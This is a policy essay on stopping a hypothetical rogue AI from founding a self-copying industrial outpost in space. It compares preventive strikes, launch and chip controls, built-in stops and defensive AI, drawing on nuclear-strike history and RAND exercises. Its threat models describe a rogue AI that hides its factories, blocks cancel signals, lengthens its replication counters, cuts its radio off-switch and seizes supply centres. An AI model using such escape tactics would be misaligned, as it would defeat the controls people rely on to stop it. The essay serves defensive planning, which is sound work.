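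*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about states competing over advanced AI, gives some reason to take that risk seriously. In it, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. So a government that bombed a nuclear power's lunar base by mistake would still have to fear retaliation. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its real state. The 20% in the example would be a judgement, and another government might put it at 2% or 60%.

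A better weapon makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If a strike now were certain to succeed, L would have to be only five times C. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds a related problem in a model of states that build up their arms. The threat of attack deters a build-up and peace lasts if rivals can see the build-up perfectly. But when a build-up can go undetected, rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that one is happening. A company with a harmless lunar factory would therefore have good reason to let inspectors in.

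Governments could also wait a few months without waiting until they were certain. Suppose those months of observation would identify half of all harmless outposts as harmless, but would cut the strike's chance of success from 80% to 65%. Waiting a few months would then be better than either striking at once or waiting for certainty if L was between 4.4 and 13.3 times C.

A long flight would also give governments more time to decide. If the weapons took a year to reach an asteroid, governments could launch them on weak evidence and steer them away if the outpost turned out to be harmless. If they could still cancel the attack a month before impact, they would have 11 more months to investigate. A three-day flight to the Moon would give them almost no extra time.

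Launching early would carry risks. The AI could bury its factories during the flight, or interfere with a signal to cancel the attack. It might also attack Earth first. Van Evera notes that states have almost never gone to war because they expected another state to attack them out of fear, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threats and so don't expect others to fear them. A rogue AI would have good reason to expect governments to fear it.

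### What happened with nuclear programmes

No government has had to decide whether to attack a self-copying factory, but several have watched a rival's nuclear programme and considered bombing it.

By 1963, the United States had followed China's nuclear programme for several years. That year, President Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping it and got no encouragement. A State Department paper in April 1964 estimated that bombing the plants would put them out of action for perhaps four to five years at best. It concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify the political costs and military risks. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike that concentrated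 on plutonium production could have left the uranium production untouched.

In October 1980, the Israeli cabinet approved a plan to attack Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had agreed to supply in 1975. On 7 June 1981, eight aircraft dropped 16 bombs and wrecked the reactor. The cabinet had a clear deadline because Israel wanted to act before Iraq began running the reactor, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material.

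France never replaced the reactor, but Iraq expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium instead. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition's target list included only two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20. Historians still disagree about whether the 1981 attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

Iran had much longer to prepare. An opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed the one under a mountain at Fordow in 2009. From late 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its programme would be too well buried and spread out for an Israeli attack to stop it. The window for attacking an outpost in space would close similarly, but because of exponential growth rather than burial and dispersal.

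Israel did not launch a large attack on Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, more than 13 years after Barak's warning. By then, Iran's Fordow site was largely immune to Israel's bombs, but the United States had heavier ones and joined the attack. The window for an effective attack can therefore differ between countries. In space, a country without large rockets might press for an early strike while one with a large arsenal preferred to wait.

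The 2025 strikes badly damaged Natanz and Fordow. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade, and inspectors could no longer check where it was. The longer campaign in 2026 did not establish what had happened to the uranium, and construction continued at Pickaxe Mountain.

| Programme | First clear warning | Time before an attack | What the attack destroyed | What survived or came back |
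|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 1960 | No attack, and a first bomb test in 1964 | Nothing | The whole programme |
| Iraq | 1975 | About five and a half years | One reactor | A larger secret programme at many sites |
| Iran | 2002 | Almost 23 years | Much of the main enrichment sites | Probably the enriched uranium, and a new underground site |

Israel approved the Osirak attack about five years after the French deal. In the usual example, a decision at that speed would have come roughly seven months before the deadline, and one as slow as the decision on Iran would have come about 17 years after it. These programmes weren't doubling every year, though, and leaders might move faster against something that was. The Osirak case suggests that a deadline everyone can see helps governments decide in time.

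The people who knew how to rebuild survived both attacks, just as an outpost's knowledge would survive in any copy of the AI. But a strike may delay a nuclear programme for years, whereas a half-destroyed outpost could soon regrow because it can copy itself.

China is the strongest precedent for waiting, because it has never used its nuclear weapons and other countries can threaten to retaliate if it does. An AI would also have factories to lose, but the threat to destroy them would weaken as the outpost outgrew what Earth's weapons could destroy.

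The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a mistaken preventive attack can do. The United States and its allies invaded largely because they believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. More than 100,000 Iraqis and nearly 4,500 American troops died in the war that followed. Leaders who remembered it might demand stronger evidence before attacking an outpost, even if waiting were more dangerous than it had been with Iraq.

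### What slowed officials in RAND's exercises

Several experienced officials have already rehearsed a crisis caused by a rogue AI, though one on Earth. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

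In each two-hour exercise, participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

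Uncertainty about the attacker divided the participants most. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

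An outpost could cause the same confusion, because a strange factory on the Moon might belong to a rival government. The exercise's designers settled the matter after a week by writing the answer into the scenario, but a real government would have to work it out for itself. Leaders would also have less reason to act against an outpost that had harmed nobody than after 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

Even when they knew an AI was responsible, the participants lacked ways to respond. In all four exercises they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which ones or whether the government could do it. They would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. They also wanted to attack the AI and discussed options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics, but they didn't know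 which would work.

Participants also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the matter both wanted a plan for talking to the public.

Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever had attacked, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected, so that they would not have to wait for proof. A government worried about an outpost could likewise pause shipments, point more telescopes at the outpost and prepare weapons before knowing who controlled it. Those steps would shorten the response delay without committing anyone to a strike. Participants also wanted a private channel to China and rules for fighting an AI to be set up before a crisis.

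The exercises are weak evidence of how long a real decision would take. They involved only the American side, and Smith and colleagues designed them to find gaps in preparation, not to measure speed. But the participants found that they lacked basic information and tools even though they did not have to persuade other governments, design a spacecraft or wait for a launch date.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND paper, recommends that governments agree beforehand on what counts as losing control of an AI and how to recognise it. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. For an outpost, the agreed criteria might include a factory that no longer obeys its owner's commands and keeps expanding, so that governments would have less to argue about if this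 happened.

### Copies left on Earth

A strike in space would not end the threat unless people also removed any copies of the AI still running on Earth. Those copies could try to launch another seed or pass what they had learned to any surviving sites. They could also retaliate by attacking power grids and communications.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, found that governments are poorly equipped to counter a rogue AI. It examined three methods that the United States might use on its own, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world.

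The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and data centres might survive. The explosions could cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.

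Shutting down the Internet would also be difficult. Physically disconnecting its main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic might still flow through other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its actions, without removing the copies already running.

People could instead release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to hunt down its copies. The hunters might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, but it is highly speculative. Restrictions that kept the hunters under human control might make them too weak to win, but without restrictions they could become a second rogue AI.

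Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis, so prevention is especially important. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a single data centre, and looks only briefly at physical strikes, which he thinks would be hard to carry out worldwide. Governments that had prepared together might do better with many local shutdowns than with any of the three methods he examines.

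Fighting the AI on Earth could also make it harder to attack the outpost. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse or an Internet shutdown could disable the launch sites and tracking stations needed for the attack. If governments first spent a year clearing the AI from Earth's networks, an outpost that doubled yearly would be twice as large by the time they finished. If they attacked the outpost first, the AI's copies on Earth might sabotage the weapons before launch.

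## Whether prevention is more credible than a strike

A strike on an outpost could come too late, miss a site, or never be launched because governments cannot agree. Stopping the first seed would avoid these problems. *Prevention* means measures that stop a self-expanding foothold from forming, such as refusing a launch licence or withholding chips. A policy is *credible* if the governments behind it could and would carry it out when the time came.

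The case that prevention is more credible than a strike has four premises:

1. Stopping a seed costs less than destroying a grown outpost.
2. Launches and chip supplies are few and easy to see, so governments can control them.
3. Prevention does not require proof that a particular AI is hostile.
4. Governments are likelier to enforce a routine rule than to start a war in space.

### What prevention costs

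A few inspectors can hold back a seed on the launch pad. Once it is working on the Moon, destroying it takes two weapons in the usual example, and 200 after 6.6 doublings. At the price of NASA's DART spacecraft, 200 weapons would cost up to $65 billion. If inspecting a launch cost $1 million (an assumed figure), checking all 329 launch attempts in 2025 would have cost about half a per cent as much.

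The larger drawback of prevention is that people would give up the industry self-copying machines could build. In a 1980 study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, a NASA team calculated how soon a self-copying factory would repay its investors after growing a thousandfold over 20 years. If the original factory could make goods worth its own price in a year, and investors wanted 10% interest, the enlarged factory would repay them in two days. If the original could make only a hundredth as much, repayment would take eight months. Ellery made a similar point about launch costs. At the prices he assumed, landing a one-tonne self-copying machine on the Moon would cost $2 billion. If it made 1,000 copies of itself, which would take under seven generations, the cost would fall to $2 million per machine.

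Both calculations assume demand for the factories' goods, and the NASA team noted that a large supply of goods would lower prices. Even so, banning all self-copying industry could cost far more than a strike force.

A narrower rule, requiring only that electronics come from Earth, would give up much less. Lunar factories like those Metzger and colleagues describe could still make about 95% of their own mass, and governments could stop their growth by stopping deliveries.

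### Watching launches and chips

Governments have a legal basis for controlling launches. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A government could therefore demand to inspect a payload before licensing its launch. Article XII also requires countries to open their stations on the Moon to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis. But the treaty sets no standard for which launches a government should refuse, creates no inspectorate, and gives no similar right to visit satellites in orbit.

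So few launches now go far from Earth that inspectors could examine each of their payloads closely. Low orbit is harder to police, because an AI could launch a seed in pieces and assemble it there. If SpaceX only just met the deadlines in its licence for orbital data centres, it would launch 500,000 satellites between November 2038 and November 2040, or about 680 a day. That is 55 times the rate at which the world launched satellites in 2025.

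At that rate inspectors would have to rely on samples. If they opened a random tenth of all cargoes and always recognised what they found, a single illicit cargo would have a 90% chance of getting through, but twenty would have only a 12% chance of all getting through. The slow-growing version of Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry needs 12 tonnes from Earth, or 20 cargoes of 600 kilograms, so sampling would probably catch it. But it would probably miss a single 390-kilogram cargo of chips, which in an earlier example was enough for an outpost to outgrow Earth's weapons.

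Governments would therefore have to control chips before they reached the launch site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests tracking advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and building location reporting into the chips themselves. The aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states, but the same records could reveal before a launch that some were missing. Tracking the most advanced chips is feasible because few companies make them. The simple chips that control motors and valves would be harder to track, since manufacturers sell billions of them a year. Governments could therefore deny an outpost new computers for the AI much more easily than controllers for its diggers.

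Orbital data centres could also undermine these controls, because they would legally put a large stock of chips in space. If each satellite carried ten kilograms of electronics that an AI could reuse (another assumed figure), 39 satellites would hold 390 kilograms. The AI would still have to get the parts to the Moon and land them intact, which the satellites aren't built to do. But it would make little sense to ration chips for a lunar base while licensing a million data centres in orbit.

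### Rules that apply to every factory

A rule against self-copying factories would cover every AI and every owner, so governments could enforce it without knowing any particular AI's goals. A mistaken refusal would also do less harm than a mistaken strike. If a factory has a 1% chance of becoming a hostile outpost, refusing to license it is worthwhile when the loss averted is more than 99 times the benefit given up. For a factory worth $10 billion, the loss averted would have to exceed about $1 trillion. Refusing a licence to a domestic company is very unlikely to start a war, whereas bombing a foreign lunar base on the same evidence might.

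Deciding which factories the rule should forbid is harder. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, a lunar industry becomes self-sufficient gradually, and no single step turns it into a self-copying factory. Governments could instead forbid particular abilities, such as making chips off Earth, or limit the stock of spare parts. In the earlier blockade example, the limit would be about 39 tonnes of electronics, or 390 kilograms if an AI could redesign the machines to need a hundredth as much from Earth.

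The NASA team considered selling factories that could make goods but not copies of themselves. It called them "mules", after the sterile offspring of a horse and a donkey, and suggested leaving out some vital software or manufacturing process. But it also expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let these factories copy themselves again. Once the technology was available in any form, the team found it hard to see how any government or company could stop it from spreading for long.

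How well a mule works as a safeguard depends on what its makers leave out. Leaving out software would hardly slow a rogue AI, which could write its own or receive a copy by radio. It is safer to leave out a machine, because the AI would have to launch one or build it from local material. The safest mule would probably lack a chip plant, which is the hardest part to replace.

### Stops built into the machines

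Designers could also build a stop into factories that can copy themselves. The NASA team proposed a counter that would end copying after a set number, and a radio command from Earth that would cut a factory's main power line. Smaller machines, weighing 100 kilograms to ten tonnes, might become too numerous to control this way, so the team suggested predator machines that would take them apart.

Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a counter that Ellery modelled on human cells, which can normally divide only 40 to 60 times. Each machine's memory would end in a tail of blank memory cells, which would shorten by one cell with each copying. Once the tail was gone, further copying would delete part of the instructions. If parent and copy both lost a cell each time, a six-cell tail would allow 64 machines and a seven-cell tail would allow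 128. In the usual example, where Earth can destroy 100 sites, the longest safe tail would be six cells.

Such stops would work better against a malfunction than against a rogue AI. The NASA team listed four abilities that a machine would need to find and defeat its own off-switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and rebuilding its own hardware. A machine that lacked any of these would probably fail. But an AI that could run and repair a lunar factory would probably have all four, and could lengthen the tail or disconnect the radio receiver.

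In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), the NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen proposed controlling the growth of self-replicating factories through the way they were organised. The first factory would keep the master plan and give its copies only the programs they needed for their own work. An optional intelligent system, present only at the top levels, would handle unexpected situations but have no access to the automatic controls that kept each factory running. Growth would stop at a planned capacity, and the factories could then dismantle their copying equipment and reuse the parts.

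This would make it harder for one faulty factory to disrupt the rest. But if the factories' owners wanted more growth, they could convert part of the production plant back into copying equipment, and an AI that took over the factories could do the same. An AI that captured the first factory would also have the master plan. Von Tiesenhausen left open at what points people should be able to intervene.

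In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben propose using several safeguards at once for a lunar factory, an approach inspired by the Royal Navy's layered air defences. The table lists these safeguards. Its last column adds a case that Ellery and Eiben do not discuss, in which a rogue AI has taken over the machines.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What a rogue AI could do |
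|---|---|---|
| A central plant builds all the machines | The machines cannot copy themselves | Seize the plant |
| Salt comes only from Earth | People on Earth can stop copying | Extract sodium and chlorine from lunar soil, slowly |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from one supply centre on the Moon | Closing the centre stops copying | Seize the centre |
| The machines' neural networks are fixed | The machines cannot learn new behaviour | Install its own controllers |
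| Machines can receive signals but not send them to one another | They cannot pool their computing power | Add transmitters |
| Error-correcting codes protect the instructions | Copies do not evolve | Change the instructions on purpose |

Ellery and Eiben consider the central plant impractical because it would prevent exponential growth, the main attraction of a self-copying factory. Of the other five options, withholding salt would probably work best against a rogue AI because people on Earth would still control the supply, but it would not work on Mars.

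They also doubt that anyone could fully control how such machines learn and evolve, and warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives "an illusion of control". Any built-in stop carries the same danger. For example, a government that trusted a copy counter might license a factory it would otherwise have refused.

A rogue AI could get around licensing by taking over a licensed factory. So governments can avoid having to prove hostility only if they limit what every factory can do, including those with trustworthy owners. If they exempted trusted owners, they would have to judge whether each owner could keep control of its AI for decades.

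### Whether governments would enforce the rules

Governments routinely license launches and radio frequencies, which is the best evidence for the fourth premise. But the way the United States licensed orbital data centres in 2026 suggests the rules might not address the danger.

A public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of its million satellites as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star. Ten months after SpaceX applied, the FCC approved part of the plan and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the conditions as spectrum restrictions, safeguards against interference and deployment deadlines. None of these conditions addresses the operator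 losing control of the AI on board. The deadlines, which keep companies from holding unused frequencies that others want, even encourage SpaceX to launch quickly.

Critics have mostly raised other concerns. In its comments to the FCC, the Secure World Foundation praised SpaceX's record on safety and debris but called for a thorough technical review, including the effects on the atmosphere and astronomy. In July a coalition represented by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, asked the FCC to pause all applications for orbital data centres and carry out an environmental review (Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026)). When the FCC approved SpaceX's plan, it said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Because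 the FCC takes such a narrow view of its job, it seems unlikely to add a test for rogue AI unless Congress tells it to.

Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, blames divided responsibility. The FCC handles frequencies, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches, and several other agencies have smaller roles. Tokos wants them to form a joint task force to examine market power, the environment and whether the technology would work. Such a task force could also examine what a hijacked facility could build. But the government has been trying to speed up approvals. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a quick way to authorise activities that Article VI covers but existing licences do not.

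Commercial and national rivalry would make strict rules harder to pass. Four of the nine companies that the Secure World Foundation lists are not American, so an American ban might give the market to foreign companies. Launches are more concentrated, with SpaceX making more than half of the world's attempts in 2025. Tokos points out that even Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, use SpaceX rockets. Inspectors could check a large share of the world's space cargo at SpaceX's launch sites, but SpaceX also wants to build factories on the Moon.

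Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would honour a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI. Militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would expect the other to cheat. A ban on self-copying lunar factories would be just as tempting to break, but it would be easier to verify because a working factory gives off heat that telescopes can detect. AI training is harder to spot because a company can do it in a data centre that looks like any other.

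### Why one failure might be enough

Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only four countries are known to have built their first nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, because a bomb cannot make more bombs, but a single failure to stop a self-copying outpost might be enough to let many more follow. If prevention had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be 39%. Even with a 0.1% chance each year, it would be 5%.

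Scientists have debated a similar problem on the scale of the galaxy. Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced species much older than humanity would have built self-copying probes, which could explore the galaxy in less than 300 million years. Nobody has seen such a probe, so he concluded that no such species exists.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would not build self-copying probes, because it could not be sure of controlling them. A one-tonne machine needs only 72 doublings to reach the mass of Earth. Sagan and Newman thought that civilisations would prevent anyone from building interstellar versions, tightly restrict self-copying machines at home, and destroy any that others had let loose.

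Tipler's argument requires only that one species ignored this advice, so Sagan and Newman had to rely on civilisations policing one another as well as restraining themselves. The lack of visible probes does not settle the dispute, because a galaxy where prevention always works would look much like one with no other civilisations. Policing would matter on Earth too, because a rogue AI could break a rule that every government obeyed.

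The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case for restraint in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophes more likely by giving people new weapons, such as asteroids they could steer towards Earth, and putting dangerous technologies beyond the reach of the authorities that restrain them here. Self-sufficient settlements would be very hard to bring back under control, so restraint has to come first. Deudney would still use space to monitor Earth and support arms control, but he would put off colonisation.

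A ban on factories on the Moon would be easier to verify than detailed licensing, which requires checking what each factory can do, and it would leave no factories there for a rogue AI to take over. But people would give up most of the benefits of space industry, and if somebody broke the ban, Earth would have nothing nearby to respond with.

### Sending a defensive AI first

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that, if people can align superintelligent AI, they should give control of defensive AIs to organisations that intend to occupy enough of space to keep attackers from using it. The defenders would also have to develop new weapons technology before an attacker did.

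One version of this would be a force stationed near the Moon that could not copy itself. If it cut the response delay from a year to a week, the window in the usual example would grow from 5.6 years to 6.6. Against an outpost that doubled monthly, it would create a window of 6.4 months where there would otherwise be none. But the force would still have a fixed number of weapons, so the outpost would eventually outgrow it.

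To keep a strike possible indefinitely, the defenders would have to expand as fast as the outpost, which would require a self-copying industry of their own. If the AI running that industry stopped obeying people, it would already have a foothold in space, and the industry could be far too large for Earth to destroy by the time anyone noticed.

An example with invented probabilities shows how trustworthy the defensive AI would have to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rogue AI will start an outpost, and Earth has an 80% chance of destroying it in time. The risk that a rogue outpost survives is then 1%. Even a defensive industry that made such an outpost impossible would be an improvement only if its own chance of going rogue was below 1%. The proposal covers only AIs that people can align, but people would have to be very sure of that before the launch.

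It is also unclear how far the defenders would have to expand. The solar system has so much material that they might have to keep expanding for decades, and rival countries would probably not let one country's AI do that. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases on the Moon and nuclear weapons stationed anywhere in space.

### What sabotage loses when the hardware leaves Earth

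Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries can already deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The threats escalate from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and then to attacks on other assets. Data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting one above ground, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long.

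Several of these threats would be weaker in orbit. A data centre on Earth depends on a power supply, a cooling system and staff whom a rival could bribe or blackmail. A satellite has its own solar panels and radiators, and nobody on board. An attacker might have to disable thousands of satellites rather than one large building, and the debris could damage the attacker's own satellites. An attacker could still hack the satellites while they took commands from the ground. Attacking data centres in orbit would also spare civilians, which is the reason Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities.

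An outpost on the Moon or an asteroid would be even harder to sabotage, because spies could not easily get inside and an attack would take days or months to arrive. Countries could still sabotage the chip plants and launch sites on Earth that supplied it, but that would stop working once the outpost could make everything it needed.

Deterrence would also have less effect on a rogue AI than on a government. A government can cancel a project to avoid sabotage, and it has cities and trade to lose. A rogue AI would gain little by stopping unless it trusted people to leave it alone. Sabotage is therefore more useful before launch, because a country would have less reason to build a self-copying factory if it expected its rivals to wreck it on the ground.

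### A strike force as a backup

A strike force would reduce the risk that prevention leaves, but it could also add risks of its own. Suppose prevention leaves a 10% chance that a hostile outpost gets started, and a ready force has an 80% chance of destroying it. The force then cuts the risk of a surviving outpost from 10% to 2%, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than eight percentage points to the risk of an equally bad disaster, such as a nuclear war. If prevention leaves only a 1% chance of an outpost, the same force cuts the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, and an added risk of even one point would make it a mistake.

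The force might also make prevention work better. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force, and a company would be less likely to build a forbidden factory if governments could destroy it. Prevention would also help the force, because launch records would show where to look for an outpost and limits on chips would keep it small.

A strike force could start an arms race, because weapons that could destroy a rogue outpost could also destroy a rival's lunar base. The rival might respond by burying the base, spreading it over several places and storing enough chips to survive a blockade. If a rogue AI later took over that base, it would have these protections from the start. A strike force could therefore encourage the self-sufficient, well-protected bases that prevention is meant to stop.

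Joint control could reduce this risk. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest joint off-switches for AI projects. If several governments could each cut off power to a lunar factory, they would have less reason to aim missiles at it, although a rogue AI might disable the switch. A jointly controlled strike force would also look less threatening, but one government could delay an attack until it was too late.

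### How the policies compare

| | Prevention | Strike from Earth | Defensive presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for inspections, very high for a total ban on self-copying industry | Up to $65 billion for 200 weapons at DART's price, and more as the outpost grows | Very high at first, though a self-copying industry might later pay for itself |
| Warning needed | None about a particular AI, but inspectors must spot illicit cargo | Enough to find every site and decide before the window closes | Less than for a strike from Earth, because the weapons are nearby |
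| Effect of one failure | An outpost gets started, but Earth may still have time to destroy it | A surviving site can regrow the outpost | The defence could itself become the foothold |
| Likelihood of being carried out | Good for ordinary licensing, uncertain for limits on factories and chips | Low without ready weapons and agreed grounds for using them | Low for now, given the treaty, rival countries and the lack of trustworthy AI |

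Prevention is the most credible of the three because governments could begin with powers they already have, and if it failed, there would still be time for a strike. But credibility also depends on intent, and the licensing decisions of 2026 give little sign that governments intend to use those powers against a rogue AI. A rule that chips must come from Earth would probably be easiest to pass now, while no company has a chip plant on the Moon that it would have to close.
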